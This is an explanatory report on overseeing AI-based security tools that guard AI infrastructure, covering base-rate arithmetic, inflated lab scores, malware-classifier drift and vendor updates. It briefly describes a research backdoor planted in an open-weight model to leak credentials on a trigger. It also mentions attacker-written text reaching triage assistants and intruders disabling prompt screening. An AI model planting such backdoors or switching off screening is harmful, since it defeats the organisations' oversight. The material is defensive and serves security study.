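# Oversight of AI-Based Security Tools and Dependence on Their Vendors in Protecting AI Infrastructure

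## What AI-based security tools do and what they protect

Organisations that train and run AI systems protect them with security products, many of which now contain trained models. An AI-based security tool is a product that uses a trained model to detect, rank, explain or respond to threats, or to find flaws in software. AI infrastructure means the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which encode its abilities), the training and inference clusters, data stores, build pipelines, model gateways and accounts on which an AI system depends. In its preliminary draft Cyber AI Profile, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes securing the components of AI systems from using AI for cyber defence. A company that runs a machine-learning detector on its own training cluster is doing both, so any weakness in the detector also weakens the protection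 of the model.

Companies usually buy their detectors. As Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a target can contract out part of its defence, with antivirus software from one firm and protection against flooding attacks from another. This makes sense because a vendor with thousands of customers sees far more attacks than any one of them does. But these detectors are harder to inspect than older security software, because machine learning infers their rules from examples instead of having programmers write them by hand. Rhode (2023), in *AI for Security*, a guide for the British Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, notes that nobody needs to know how the finished model turns inputs into outputs, and counts this as both an advantage and a disadvantage.

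### Four kinds of tool

Detectors on machines and networks make up the most mature market. They take in files, records of running programs, network traffic and log-ins, and return a label or a score. Some learn from examples that experts have marked as malicious or benign. Others build a profile of normal behaviour and flag departures from it, so an analyst must work out whether a strange log-in is an intruder or an engineer working at an unusual hour. Depending on its settings, a detector may only raise an alert, or it may quarantine a file, stop a program or cut a machine off from the network on its own. In 2023, according to Rhode, commercial products generally used models to detect threats and hand-written rules to respond to them, because a response that nobody had explicitly programmed might interrupt the business.

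Bot scoring detects automated requests as they reach a website or programming interface. A model uses features of each request, such as its origin, its timing and the way the client software presents itself, to estimate how likely it is that a program sent it. A rule set by the site's owner then lets the request through, requires proof that a person sent it, or blocks it.

In a large organisation, detectors raise more alerts than analysts can read, so vendors sell language-model assistants to help process them. An assistant receives the alert along with the surrounding logs and the records of who owns the machine. It then describes what probably happened, assigns a priority and suggests a verdict. Cautious customers limit the assistant to this, while others also allow it to run further searches, disable accounts or close alerts that look harmless. Permission to close alerts deserves more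 attention than it tends to get, because an assistant that closes one in error can cause the organisation to miss an attack its detector had caught. The attacker may also have written some of the text the assistant reads.

Classifiers that screen prompts and outputs protect the AI system from misuse by its users, and sometimes protect those users from harmful outputs. They take a prompt, an uploaded document or a draft reply and estimate the probability that it belongs to a forbidden category. The classifier may then block the exchange, substitute a refusal or mark the account for review before the user sees an answer. Model providers do not always supply this screening. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that closed models frequently come with guardrails and monitoring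 from their provider, while open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) often come without them. An organisation that runs such an open-weight model has to build or buy its own screening.

Similar screening can protect training data. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of controls for the most heavily protected AI laboratories, requires automated detection and human review of all external data before it enters the protected environment. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, and they list the problem as open.

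Models that find and patch software flaws work away from live traffic. They read source code or compiled programs and report suspected vulnerabilities. Rhode's 2023 guide described machine-learning models as limited in their ability to name the type of flaw or recommend a remedy, but current language models routinely propose patches as well. Without being asked, such a tool may only file a report, or it may change the code. An organisation that lets the tool merge its own patches has given it write access to the software on which everything else runs.

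### What an attacker would gain from AI infrastructure

Most accounts put model weights first among the assets to protect. RAND, an American research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that this is because weights condense the computing power, data and algorithmic work of a whole training effort into a file that a thief can copy. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the stolen file, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The developer cannot monitor how the stolen copy is used.

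An attacker may prefer to alter a model's weights and leave them in place. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open-weight model from Alibaba, so that the model handed over a project's credentials when it encountered a trigger. The researchers doubted that existing security tools would detect the backdoor. The Microsoft and NVIDIA paper says that testing a model's behaviour cannot establish which file it is, and therefore recommends checking cryptographic signatures before any testing.

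The rest of the infrastructure matters partly because intruders can use it to reach the weights, and each part is useful to them in a different way. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* lists components including processors, storage, logging and identity services, the software that serves models, and the gateways through which users reach the models.

Attackers can steal scarce computing power from training and inference clusters or sabotage long, expensive runs. *Data Center Security* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, argues that data centres attract foreign adversaries because they hold concentrated data and export-controlled chips and depend on control systems, such as those for cooling, that an attacker can manipulate.

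Data stores hold training sets, customers' prompts and the models' replies. According to Thiergart and colleagues, an adversary who can write to the inputs can poison a model or plant a backdoor, and one who can read enough outputs can train an imitation. Research notes and code describe the methods behind the model, and those methods can leak through a conversation as easily as through a network.

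A build pipeline is the chain of systems that compiles, tests, signs and ships software. An attacker who controls it can run code on every machine that trusts the organisation's signature. The model gateway passes prompts in and replies out, so an intruder there can read both and may be able to switch off the screening. An intruder using a stolen account looks like an employee. Logs show an attacker what the defenders can see, and anyone who can edit them can also remove the data that detectors rely on.

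### RAND's security levels and their extensions

RAND's 2024 report catalogued 38 ways to steal model weights and defined five security levels by the type of attacker a system could probably withstand. It described a benchmark system for each level, which RAND explicitly intended as a calibration aid, not a compliance regime. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Examples of measures bearing on security tools | Independent security layers |
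|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Commercial endpoint and network security products | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Email security tools; logs of sensitive interactions | None specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Automated anomaly detection; blocking of suspicious queries | Two |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Anomaly detection over hardware-protected logs; output screening | Four |
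| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Strong limits on who may supply software and hardware | Eight |

In the table, RAND's advice on vendors changes as the security level rises. At SL1 it advised organisations to rely on existing products, because a home-made substitute would be more likely to introduce vulnerabilities than fix them. At SL5 it wanted software only from in-house teams or an extremely reliable source. An outside product that strengthens a weak defence also gives a strong enough attacker another way in, and RAND's list of attack routes includes the services and equipment that an organisation uses.

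*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds five parallel levels to these, covering the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. It names the new levels ISL1 to ISL5, renames the original ones WSL1 to WSL5, and describes 44 routes of attack. A company might reasonably protect its weights at WSL4 and its research at ISL2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

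Thiergart and colleagues turned the top level into specific controls. Their draft, version 0.1, puts systems with direct access to the weights into isolated enclaves on a network without outside connections, and permits only a minimum of approved, signed code there. A commercial detector that fetches new data from its vendor throughout the day would need a good deal of rework to fit into such an enclave. Where the protected network links separate sites, the draft requires two encryption devices in series from different suppliers.

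RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. Nevo, who led the RAND report, has since called in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for a national effort to reach it, and the task force behind the draft standard is aiming for 2028 or 2029. The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3 now, though this is a commentator's estimate and deserves some caution. If the estimate is about right, these companies are at the level where RAND's benchmark begins to rely on automated anomaly detection.

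### Counting a tool's errors

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 events, of which 100 are malicious.

| | Tool flags the event | Tool passes the event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all examined events that are malicious (100 of 1,000, or 10%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that the tool flags (45 of 900, or 5%). The miss rate is the share of malicious events that the tool fails to flag (10 of 100, or 10%). Precision is the share of the tool's alerts that are correct (90 of 135, or about 67%).

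These fractions have different denominators, and people often confuse them. In this example the false positive rate is 5%, but a third of the alerts are false, and that proportion would grow if attacks became rarer while the tool stayed the same. Overall accuracy is also misleading. The detector classifies 945 events correctly, or 94.5%, but a tool that never raised an alert would score 90%. Rhode therefore warns against judging a model by a single number and recommends breaking its errors down by type of attack.

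The table applies equally to a prompt classifier, where an event is a prompt, and to a flaw finder, where an event is a piece of code. In live use, however, nobody sees the whole table. Analysts who investigate every alert can count the 90 and the 45, but they can't count the 10 misses, which are among the 865 events that no one had a reason to open because they raised no alert.

### Deep access, constant updates and failure

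Many detectors run as privileged agents, which are security programs with deep access to a machine, pipeline or network, because they need that access to observe attacks and stop them. On a server, the agent may run partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every other program. From there it can record each program as it starts and block harmful ones before they do damage, and it is harder for malware to switch off. However, a bug in the agent can crash the machine, and an intruder who takes over the agent gains its access. If an operator installs the same agent on every node of a training cluster, any bug in it is present on every node.

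An agent's detection data goes out of date quickly. Rhode mentions thousands of new malware samples a day, far too many for a vendor to release a new version of the program for each one. Vendors instead send content updates, which are new detection data or settings for software already installed. Cloud delivery can put an update on machines around the world within minutes, often without the customer approving it. This speed is intentional, but it leaves little time to find a mistake. The usual compromise is a staged rollout, in which the vendor releases the update to a small group first and widens it only if nothing goes wrong. Some agents also send details of a suspicious file to the vendor's servers, where a larger model scores it. The protection these agents provide becomes weaker, or at least different, whenever the connection drops.

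When a security tool breaks, it either fails open, and the systems behind it keep running unprotected, or fails closed, and they stop. A prompt classifier that fails open leaves a model answering unscreened questions, while one that fails closed takes the service offline. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a control that fails closed. The security company OPAQUE has proposed keeping weights encrypted unless the hardware passes a set of checks, although its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and no real chips. The scheme would prevent a thief from using the weights on unapproved hardware, but a malfunction in the checks would also lock out the rightful owner.

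An organisation can choose differently for different parts of its system. For example, the tool guarding the model weights can fail closed, while the bot score on a public web page fails open. The choice only covers failures that the designers foresaw. A security agent that crashes the operating system stops work whatever its settings, and a model whose accuracy has decayed keeps returning verdicts, so neither setting takes effect.

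Anyone who uses one of these tools to protect AI infrastructure therefore needs to know whether its verdicts are right, who oversees it, and what happens to everything it protects when it fails or is no longer available. Oversight means checks by people or mechanisms outside the tool, with the power to correct, restrict or stop it.

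## When a security model's verdict deserves belief

Justified reliance means believing a tool's verdict as much as the evidence about its errors in the buyer's own conditions supports. Reliance is justified only for a particular kind of verdict from a particular tool at a particular site. A company might have good grounds for quarantining every file that its detector labels as a known strain of malware, but poor grounds for locking an account whenever the same detector flags a log-in as unusual.

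Buyers often rely on a tool's confidence scores, its laboratory accuracy figures or its vendor's reputation. A confidence score is the model's own estimate and needs supporting evidence like any other claim. A laboratory accuracy figure is evidence about errors, but only on the laboratory's data. A vendor's reputation is better evidence about false alarms than about misses, because a product that flooded its customers with false alarms would lose them, while an intrusion that nobody discovers doesn't harm that reputation.

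### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company's detector examines 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 are malicious. The detector has a miss rate of 1% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would look excellent in marketing material. On average, it catches 19.8 of the 20 malicious events and falsely flags about 1,000 of the 999,980 harmless ones. Analysts therefore receive about 1,020 alerts a day, of which about 2% are correct.

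The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem. Write b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false positive rate:

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The numerator is the share of all events that are malicious and flagged, and the denominator is the share flagged for any reason. In the example, b is 0.00002, so the first term is tiny and the result depends almost entirely on f.

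| False positive rate | False alarms a day | All alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10,020 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,020 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 120 | 17% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 30 | 66% |

If the vendor improved the detector until it missed nothing, precision would rise from 1.94% to 1.96%. To make half of the alerts correct, the vendor would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.002%, or one false alarm for every 50,000 harmless events.

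An alert from this detector still raises the chance that a given event is malicious from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 50. That is enough to justify having an analyst look at the event, but not letting a program cut a machine off from a training run.

The argument goes back to Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He imagined a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers produced 1,000,000 log records a day, and two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. This gives the same 20 in a million. Even a detector that caught everything would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false positive rate, a more realistic detector that caught 70% of intrusions would have 58% of its alarms be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not missed attacks,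 limit how useful an intrusion detector can be. He also believed that if too few alarms were real, the person on duty would quickly learn to ignore them, even at a site with few enough alarms to investigate them all.

Axelsson had no measured attack frequencies and described his probabilities as subjective, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If attacks were ten times as common, precision in the worked example would rise to about 17%, and five alerts in six would still be false. Even when Axelsson treated every ten records as one event, a 0.1% false positive rate gave 100 false alarms a day against at most two real intrusions.

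Precision therefore depends on both the tool and the site where it runs. If the vendor tests the same detector on files of which half are malicious, 99.9% of its alerts will be correct, even though its miss rate and false positive rate are unchanged. The vendor can truthfully quote that figure to a customer for whom only 2% of alerts will be correct.

### Why laboratory scores run high

The worked example applied the detector's laboratory error rates to the customer's network, but such rates often don't carry over. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists ten ways researchers overestimate a security model.

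| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the traffic, files or code that the tool will meet |
| Label inaccuracy | Some examples carry the wrong label, or one that later changes |
| Data snooping | Training draws on information that would not be available in practice, such as data from the future |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns an accidental marker of the malicious examples |
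| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings on the test data |
| Inappropriate baseline | Nobody compares the model with a simpler method |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The reported figure hides the errors that matter to a user |
| Base rate fallacy | Readers interpret a low false positive rate without asking how rare attacks are |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tries the model under realistic conditions |
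| Inappropriate threat model | The test ignores attacks on the model itself |

Arp and colleagues then reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences and found at least three of the pitfalls in every one. Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers at least in part, and data snooping 73%. The papers discussed a pitfall in only 22% of the cases where one arose. When they wrote to the authors, 49 replied, and all agreed that their own work might suffer from at least one pitfall.

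Arp and colleagues reran several published systems, including Drebin and Opseqs, which supply features for detecting malicious Android apps. Researchers commonly test such detectors on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious apps largely from Chinese app markets. When Arp and colleagues used malicious apps from Google's store instead, Drebin's miss rate rose from about 4% to 15%, and that of Opseqs from about 12% to 27%. The classifier had partly learned where an app came from, since one of the five features that did most to mark an app as harmless was the web address of Google's store. Drebin's overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

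Simpler methods also outperformed neural networks in two comparisons. Kitsune, an intrusion detector built from a collection of neural networks, computes 115 features for every network packet. On a recording of a botnet infection, it detected 88% of malicious packets at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A rule that only counted packets in each ten-second window and flagged unusual counts detected 99.6%. Arp and colleagues' point was that the infection in the recording was so conspicuous that detecting it proved little, not that counting packets would catch a real botnet. In a separate test on source code, a simple linear model detected 96% of flawed snippets, while the neural network VulDeePecker detected 82% at the same false positive rate of 2.9%. VulDeePecker appeared to rely on accidents of the dataset, in which buffers of certain sizes occurred almost only in safe code.

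The largest drop in accuracy was in a neighbouring field, identifying programmers by their coding style. Two systems lost 48% of their accuracy when Arp and colleagues removed unused template code that contestants had pasted into every program. After retraining without the templates, the systems ended only 6% to 7% below their original scores, so retraining can sometimes correct a model that has learned the wrong thing.

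These were academic prototypes, and a large vendor has far more varied data than a university group, but all 30 papers had passed peer review, which accuracy figures on product pages usually have not. The problem also continued after the warning. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) describes careful studies that disagree about which kind of algorithm detects intrusions best. In one, random forests (collections of decision trees) came first with 99.9% accuracy, ahead of two types of neural network at 98%, while in others neural networks came first. Le thinks test design explains the disagreement better than the algorithms do, because differences between the studies can change a score by more than the gaps between the algorithms.

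Attackers can also deliberately mislead learned detectors, so a miss rate measured on attacks that were not designed to evade the detector may be too low.

A buyer can collect better evidence locally. Rhode suggests testing on data from different sources and periods, and leaving one type of attack out of the training data to see whether the model still recognises it. She warns that public malware samples can make a product look better than it is, since other tools have often identified them already. For a detector that looks for unusual behaviour, she recommends generating true anomalies and checking whether they trigger an alert.

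A buyer can estimate the false positive rate fairly quickly this way. With a million harmless events a day, the buyer can run the tool without letting it block anything, investigate the alerts, and know within days whether the rate is nearer 0.1% or 0.002%. Estimating the miss rate takes much longer. If staff stage 20 attacks and the detector catches all 20, its true miss rate for such attacks could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Staff would need about 300 staged attacks without a miss to support a claim of 1%, and even then the result would cover only the kinds of attack they had thought of. This local evidence is more valuable than usual for a training cluster, because its scheduled jobs and enormous internal transfers may look very little like the office networks where other customers have used the tool.

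### Models that look for flaws by reading code

The clearest case of a score that fell sharply under a better test comes from research on models that find software flaws. These models are usually scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (one minus the miss rate). F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high.

In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on two benchmarks. Its F1 score was 68.26% on BigVul, a popular benchmark, and 3.09% on PrimeVul, a cleaner one they had built.

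Much of the trouble came from BigVul's labels. BigVul marked a function (a self-contained block of code) as vulnerable if the repair of a known flaw had changed it. Programmers who fix a flaw usually tidy up other code at the same time, so only about 25% of the marked functions were actually vulnerable. About 13% of the vulnerable functions in the test set were also exact copies of functions in the training set, so a model could get them right from memory. PrimeVul accepted a label only if the repair had changed no other function, or if the US national database of vulnerabilities pointed to that function. It also removed copies and tested models on newer code than they had been trained on.

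The drop to 3% somewhat overstates the model's weakness, because the model had been trained on the old, mislabelled data. After retraining on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 reached 18.05%, a fairer estimate of its ability. It was still of little practical use: when Ding and colleagues set it to flag no more than 0.5% of harmless functions, it missed about 90% of the flaws. They also tested it on pairs of functions, one flawed and one repaired, and it labelled both correctly in only 2.3% of pairs. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, did no better than random guessing on the same pairs.

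None of this would have been apparent from accuracy alone. The model trained on BigVul was 97.09% accurate on PrimeVul, but a program that called every function safe would have been 97.3% accurate.

Those results are now old, but later tests of the same kind have not produced much better ones. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) reports a best F1 of 20.69%, from a small model trained specially for the task. A simple classifier given only code metrics, which are summary measurements of the code, scored 20.32%, and general-purpose language models scored lower than both. Random guessing would score about 4%, so the models had learned something, though perhaps only that certain kinds of code tend to contain flaws.

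*SecCodePRM* (2026) asked models to judge code from an incomplete program. On one dataset, a model with 30 billion parameters had 93% accuracy but an F1 of 0, meaning it correctly identified no flaws. The larger GPT-oss-120B scored 0.5% on the same dataset and 16.5% on PrimeVul. A smaller model trained to assess security did considerably better on some of the data, so size alone did not explain the results.

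Stronger models have appeared since these tests, and a buyer should not assume that they would score the same. The models also had to judge whether a fragment of code was safe, which is unusually hard because the answer often depends on what the rest of the program passes to it. A human reviewer would check the rest of the program.

### What a confidence score adds

A confidence score can help identify which verdicts to believe only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the verdicts scored at 90% are correct. A score that is calibrated on one set of data can be badly wrong on another. Suppose a detector was trained on equal numbers of malicious and harmless events. The starting odds are even, so a score of 99% corresponds to odds of 99 to 1 that an event is malicious. In the network described earlier, the starting odds are about 1 to 50,000, so the same evidence raises the probability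 to only 0.2%. A vendor can correct for this, but needs an estimate of how common attacks are at the customer's site.

A model's score can be justified even if the model had no good reason for it. Tung, Du and colleagues (2025), in *UNTRUSTVUL*, studied four models that label functions as vulnerable and highlight the lines that contributed most to the label. For each correct detection, they compared the highlighted lines with the lines that contained the flaw, measuring overlap as the number of lines in both sets divided by the number in either. Greater confidence came with little or no increase in overlap. The correlation between the two was 0.11 for one model and between −0.19 and −0.14 for the other three, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

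In one example, the model correctly classified a function as vulnerable with nearly 100% confidence. Yet the flawed line received only 8% of the weight, while two lines on a different branch of the program received 45% between them. A developer who trusted the highlighting could easily repair the wrong line and believe the flaw was gone.

Tung and colleagues called a detection untrustworthy if the overlap was one half or less. By that standard, between 64% and 93% of the correct detections were untrustworthy, depending on the model and dataset. The standard is strict, since a model that highlights the flawed line and one harmless neighbour fails it. Highlighting methods are also an imperfect guide to what a model used. The comparison covered only correct detections, so it doesn't show whether confidence helps to tell correct verdicts from mistaken ones.

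They also built a tool to pick out the untrustworthy detections, with an F1 between 82% and 94%. These scores are weak evidence that the tool works, because where 90% of detections are untrustworthy, flagging every detection would give an F1 of about 95%. The area under the curve, which they also measured, is more convincing because flagging everything scores only 50%, the chance level. Their tool scored 70% to 88% on this measure, compared with 28% to 60% for using low confidence as a warning sign.

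### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best favourable evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2023 to 2025. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge had used simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture, but *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by one of the finalist teams, explains that the new contest used real open-source software. The final consisted of three unscored practice rounds and a scored one. Each system had to analyse programs, find the flaws and write patches, rather than only label code, and nobody could intervene once it was deployed.

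*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that the finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted (86%). They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in the real software and patched 11 of them. Each task cost about $152 on average.

Ghanem adds that the systems produced accepted patches for 68% of the planted flaws they found. That percentage may use the wrong denominator, because no whole number of patches out of the 54 flaws found rounds to 68%, but 43 out of all 63 planted flaws does. If 43 is the right number, the systems patched about 80% of the flaws they found.

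These results are unusually good evidence about missed flaws. The organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, so they could count the nine that every system missed, which no customer can do with live software. However, it took several systems together to find the other 54, and a buyer of one system may find fewer. Experts designed the planted flaws to resemble real ones, but nobody knows how many real flaws in the same programs the systems missed. The results also don't include a false positive rate.

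*SoK* (2026), a study of the competition based partly on data from its organisers, concludes that the systems can find and patch flaws in real software at scale. It also describes a persistent gap between what the individual techniques can do and how reliably the complete systems work. A buyer uses the complete system, and if it stalls halfway through a large program, even a good technique will find nothing in the other half.

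The 86% success rate does not contradict the F1 scores near 20%, because the tasks were different. The competitors could run the software, and their framework relied on fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. When a model flagged a possible flaw, the system could try to produce an input that triggered it. An input that did so was evidence of the flaw that did not depend on the model's judgement.

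### Which answers are cheap to check

For this reason, how far to rely on a verdict depends on both the tool's error rates and the time needed to check it. In the first example, analysts received 1,020 alerts a day at 2% precision. If each alert takes five minutes to investigate, the company needs 85 hours of work a day, or about eleven full-time analysts, to find 20 attacks. If a program could settle each alert in one second, checking a day's alerts would take 17 minutes, and the low precision would hardly matter.

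| Verdict | Quick check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This input crashes the program | Run the program on the input | Whether an attacker could exploit the crash |
| This patch repairs the flaw | Repeat the crashing input and run the program's tests | Whether the patch removes the cause, and whether it breaks something the tests don't cover |
| This code is flawed, with no input to prove it | None: a programmer has to read the code | Depends on the reader's skill |
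| This log-in is suspicious | Ask the account's owner through another channel | Whether the owner is the intruder |
| This prompt seeks forbidden help | A reviewer reads the prompt | What the user intends, in borderline cases |
| Nothing is wrong here | None | Almost everything |

Patches are easy to misjudge because the quick check looks complete. *PatchIsland* (2026) distinguishes a plausible patch, which stops the crash and passes the program's tests, from a correct one. A patch could stop a crash by switching off the feature that caused it, and the tests might not detect this. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge therefore examined the submitted patches by hand after the competition. A company that lets a model merge any patch that passes the tests is using a weaker standard than the competition did.

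Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much a system may do without a person: how easy verification is, how serious an error would be, whether anyone can reverse it, how urgent the action is, and how exposed the system is to attackers. These criteria can conflict. Cutting a machine off from the network is urgent and usually easy to reverse, so a company might automate it despite weak evidence, while a change to the build pipeline can wait for someone to read it.

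A verdict that nothing is wrong is the hardest to check and saves the most labour. Suppose 20 of the company's 1,020 alerts are real attacks, and it buys an assistant to close the alerts that look harmless. An assistant that closed every alert without reading it would be right 98% of the time and miss every attack. A better one might close the 1,000 false alarms and two of the attacks. Then 99.8% of its closures would be correct, and an analyst who reopened closed alerts at random would have to check about 330, on average, to find the first mistake.

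## Monitoring a security model after it is installed

The error rates in the previous section describe a detector at the time it was tested. After installation, the data or the threats can drift away from what the model learned. The vendor can retrain or replace the model without telling the customer. A sensor can stop sending records, leaving the model without input. If the vendor trains new versions on analysts' verdicts, the old version's mistakes can also enter the training data.

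Any of these failures can happen without producing an error message. A detector whose data feed has stopped raises no alerts, like a working detector on a day without attacks.

### How quickly malware classifiers decay

Researchers have measured drift mostly on malware, because public archives hold millions of files with dates attached. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists the usual causes: malware writers add functions, disguise their code or adapt it to new environments. The change may be sudden or gradual, and old patterns sometimes return. Harmless software also changes as developers adopt new operating system features.

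Data snooping concealed the problem in published scores for years. Researchers commonly shuffled their data before dividing it into training and test sets, so a model could train on malware from 2016 and then be tested on its close relatives from 2015. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) instead split 129,728 Android apps by date, training on those from 2014 and testing on those from 2015 and 2016. About 10% of the apps were malicious. One detector, Drebin, had an F1 score of 0.91 on shuffled data and 0.58 in time order. A second, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

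A neural network performed best over the two years, with an average monthly F1 of 0.64, although Drebin scored higher for the first few months. A buyer who receives frequent updates might therefore choose a different model than a buyer who runs the tool for two years inside a sealed network.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT*, doubling the collection to 259,230 apps and continuing it to 2018. They also tested classifiers on Windows programs and PDF files, where drift was less pronounced, and concluded that classifiers need regular retraining and retuning.

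The longest of these records is in *LAMDA*, for which Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. They trained four kinds of classifier on the apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The table shows the averages for LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees and had the highest starting score of the four.

| Test apps from | F1 | Miss rate | False positive rate |
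|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 (months held back from training) | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Misses rose while false alarms fell, so a detector that decays in this way produces fewer alerts. Suppose a company checks 100,000 apps, of which 1,000 are malicious. At the error rates in the first row, it gets about 3,650 alerts, 27% of them correct. At those in the last row, it gets about 1,650, of which 22% are correct. Its analysts have less than half as many alerts to review, and nearly the same share are correct, but the number of malicious apps that get through has risen from 17 to 641.

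The decline was also uneven. Scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat in 2019–22, and fell again between 2023 and 2024, so a customer can't plan its checks around a constant rate of decline. On an older collection of apps, the same method's score fell from 86% to 67% and then levelled off.

*EMBER2024* (2025) also tested a LightGBM classifier, trained mostly on Windows programs, on files that first appeared one to twelve weeks after the newest training file. This is closer to normal use, since no vendor would leave a model untouched for eleven years. The classifier detected 94.5% of the malicious files at a false positive rate of 1%, and the paper concludes that a few weeks of drift did little harm.

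The same classifier did worse on 2,709 files from 75 malware families that were absent from its training data. The area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.90, compared with 0.997 on the full test. Part of that gap is the base-rate effect, because malicious files made up half of the full test and under 1% of this one. The classifier also did worse on 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products detected at first. It had a nearly 5% chance of rating a random one of these files as less suspicious than a random harmless file, compared with under 1% for ordinary malware. This measure doesn't depend on how rare attacks are, so the base-rate effect can't explain the difference.

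The labels in all these collections come from antivirus products. A malicious file that every product still misses counts as harmless, so the true miss rates are probably somewhat higher.

### Looking for drift before the answers arrive

A customer can't simply monitor the model's F1 score for a decline, because calculating the score requires correct labels. *EMBER2024* took its labels from a second scan at least 30 days after the first.

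Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, looked for drift in the incoming files alone. Their new method uses a model to draw a boundary around most of the data and treats a change in the ratio of files outside it to files inside it as a sign of drift. They ran 400 experiments with four kinds of classifier and 20 combinations of malware families. In 80 experiments they never retrained the classifier, in 80 they retrained it at regular intervals, and in 240 they retrained it only when one of three drift detectors raised an alarm. Retraining on an alarm was far more accurate than never retraining. It was only slightly less accurate than retraining on a schedule and required fewer new models.

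This saves computing power, but someone still has to supply correct labels for each retraining. The method would probably also work less well on a live network than on a collection of malware. If the attackers in the previous section's network replaced all their techniques overnight, only 20 events in a million would change, so the ratio would move much less than it would after a change to the backup schedule.

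A detector can also withhold verdicts on unfamiliar files. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes two systems, Transcend and Transcendent, that do this when drift makes confidence low. Rhode cautions that a model may remain confident on unfamiliar examples, and that measuring their distance from known data may work better. Somebody has to choose the threshold by hand, and a threshold chosen for one problem rarely suits another. Each withheld verdict leaves a file that an analyst must examine or the company must let through.

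### Updates and feedback loops

Vendors respond to drift by retraining their models, and customers of a cloud product may not know when this happens. A new version can be better on average but worse for one customer. For example, if office customers complain about false alarms, the vendor might retrain its model to tolerate large file transfers. This would help the offices, but a company guarding model weights would lose the alert it most needs, and its acceptance test would have covered only the earlier version.

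Ghanem lists retraining or replacing a model among the decisions a person should always make, and for a detector he adds an evaluation by an independent party on data held back from training. A company can do this with its own models, but with a vendor's model it depends on whether the vendor announces new versions and lets customers delay them.

Retraining a model on analysts' labels can make it worse. Analysts investigate the events the tool flags and rarely look at the rest, so treating unflagged events as harmless mislabels every attack the tool missed. Suppose a new kind of attack produces 50 events, the tool flags 10 of them, and analysts confirm all 10. The next training set then contains 10 examples labelled malicious and 40 similar ones labelled harmless, and a model trained on it could well stop flagging the attack. The tool's precision on this attack would not reveal the problem,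 because it was 100% before retraining and cannot be calculated afterwards if the model no longer flags any of these events.

Labels can break the loop if they come from investigations that the tool's alerts didn't trigger, such as one that began with a customer's complaint or an unexplained bill for computing time. Rhode suggests reusing the findings of in-depth investigations, since these establish the truth anyway. Rhode also suggests re-evaluating a model at regular intervals and after near misses and successful attacks.

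### Checks a customer can run

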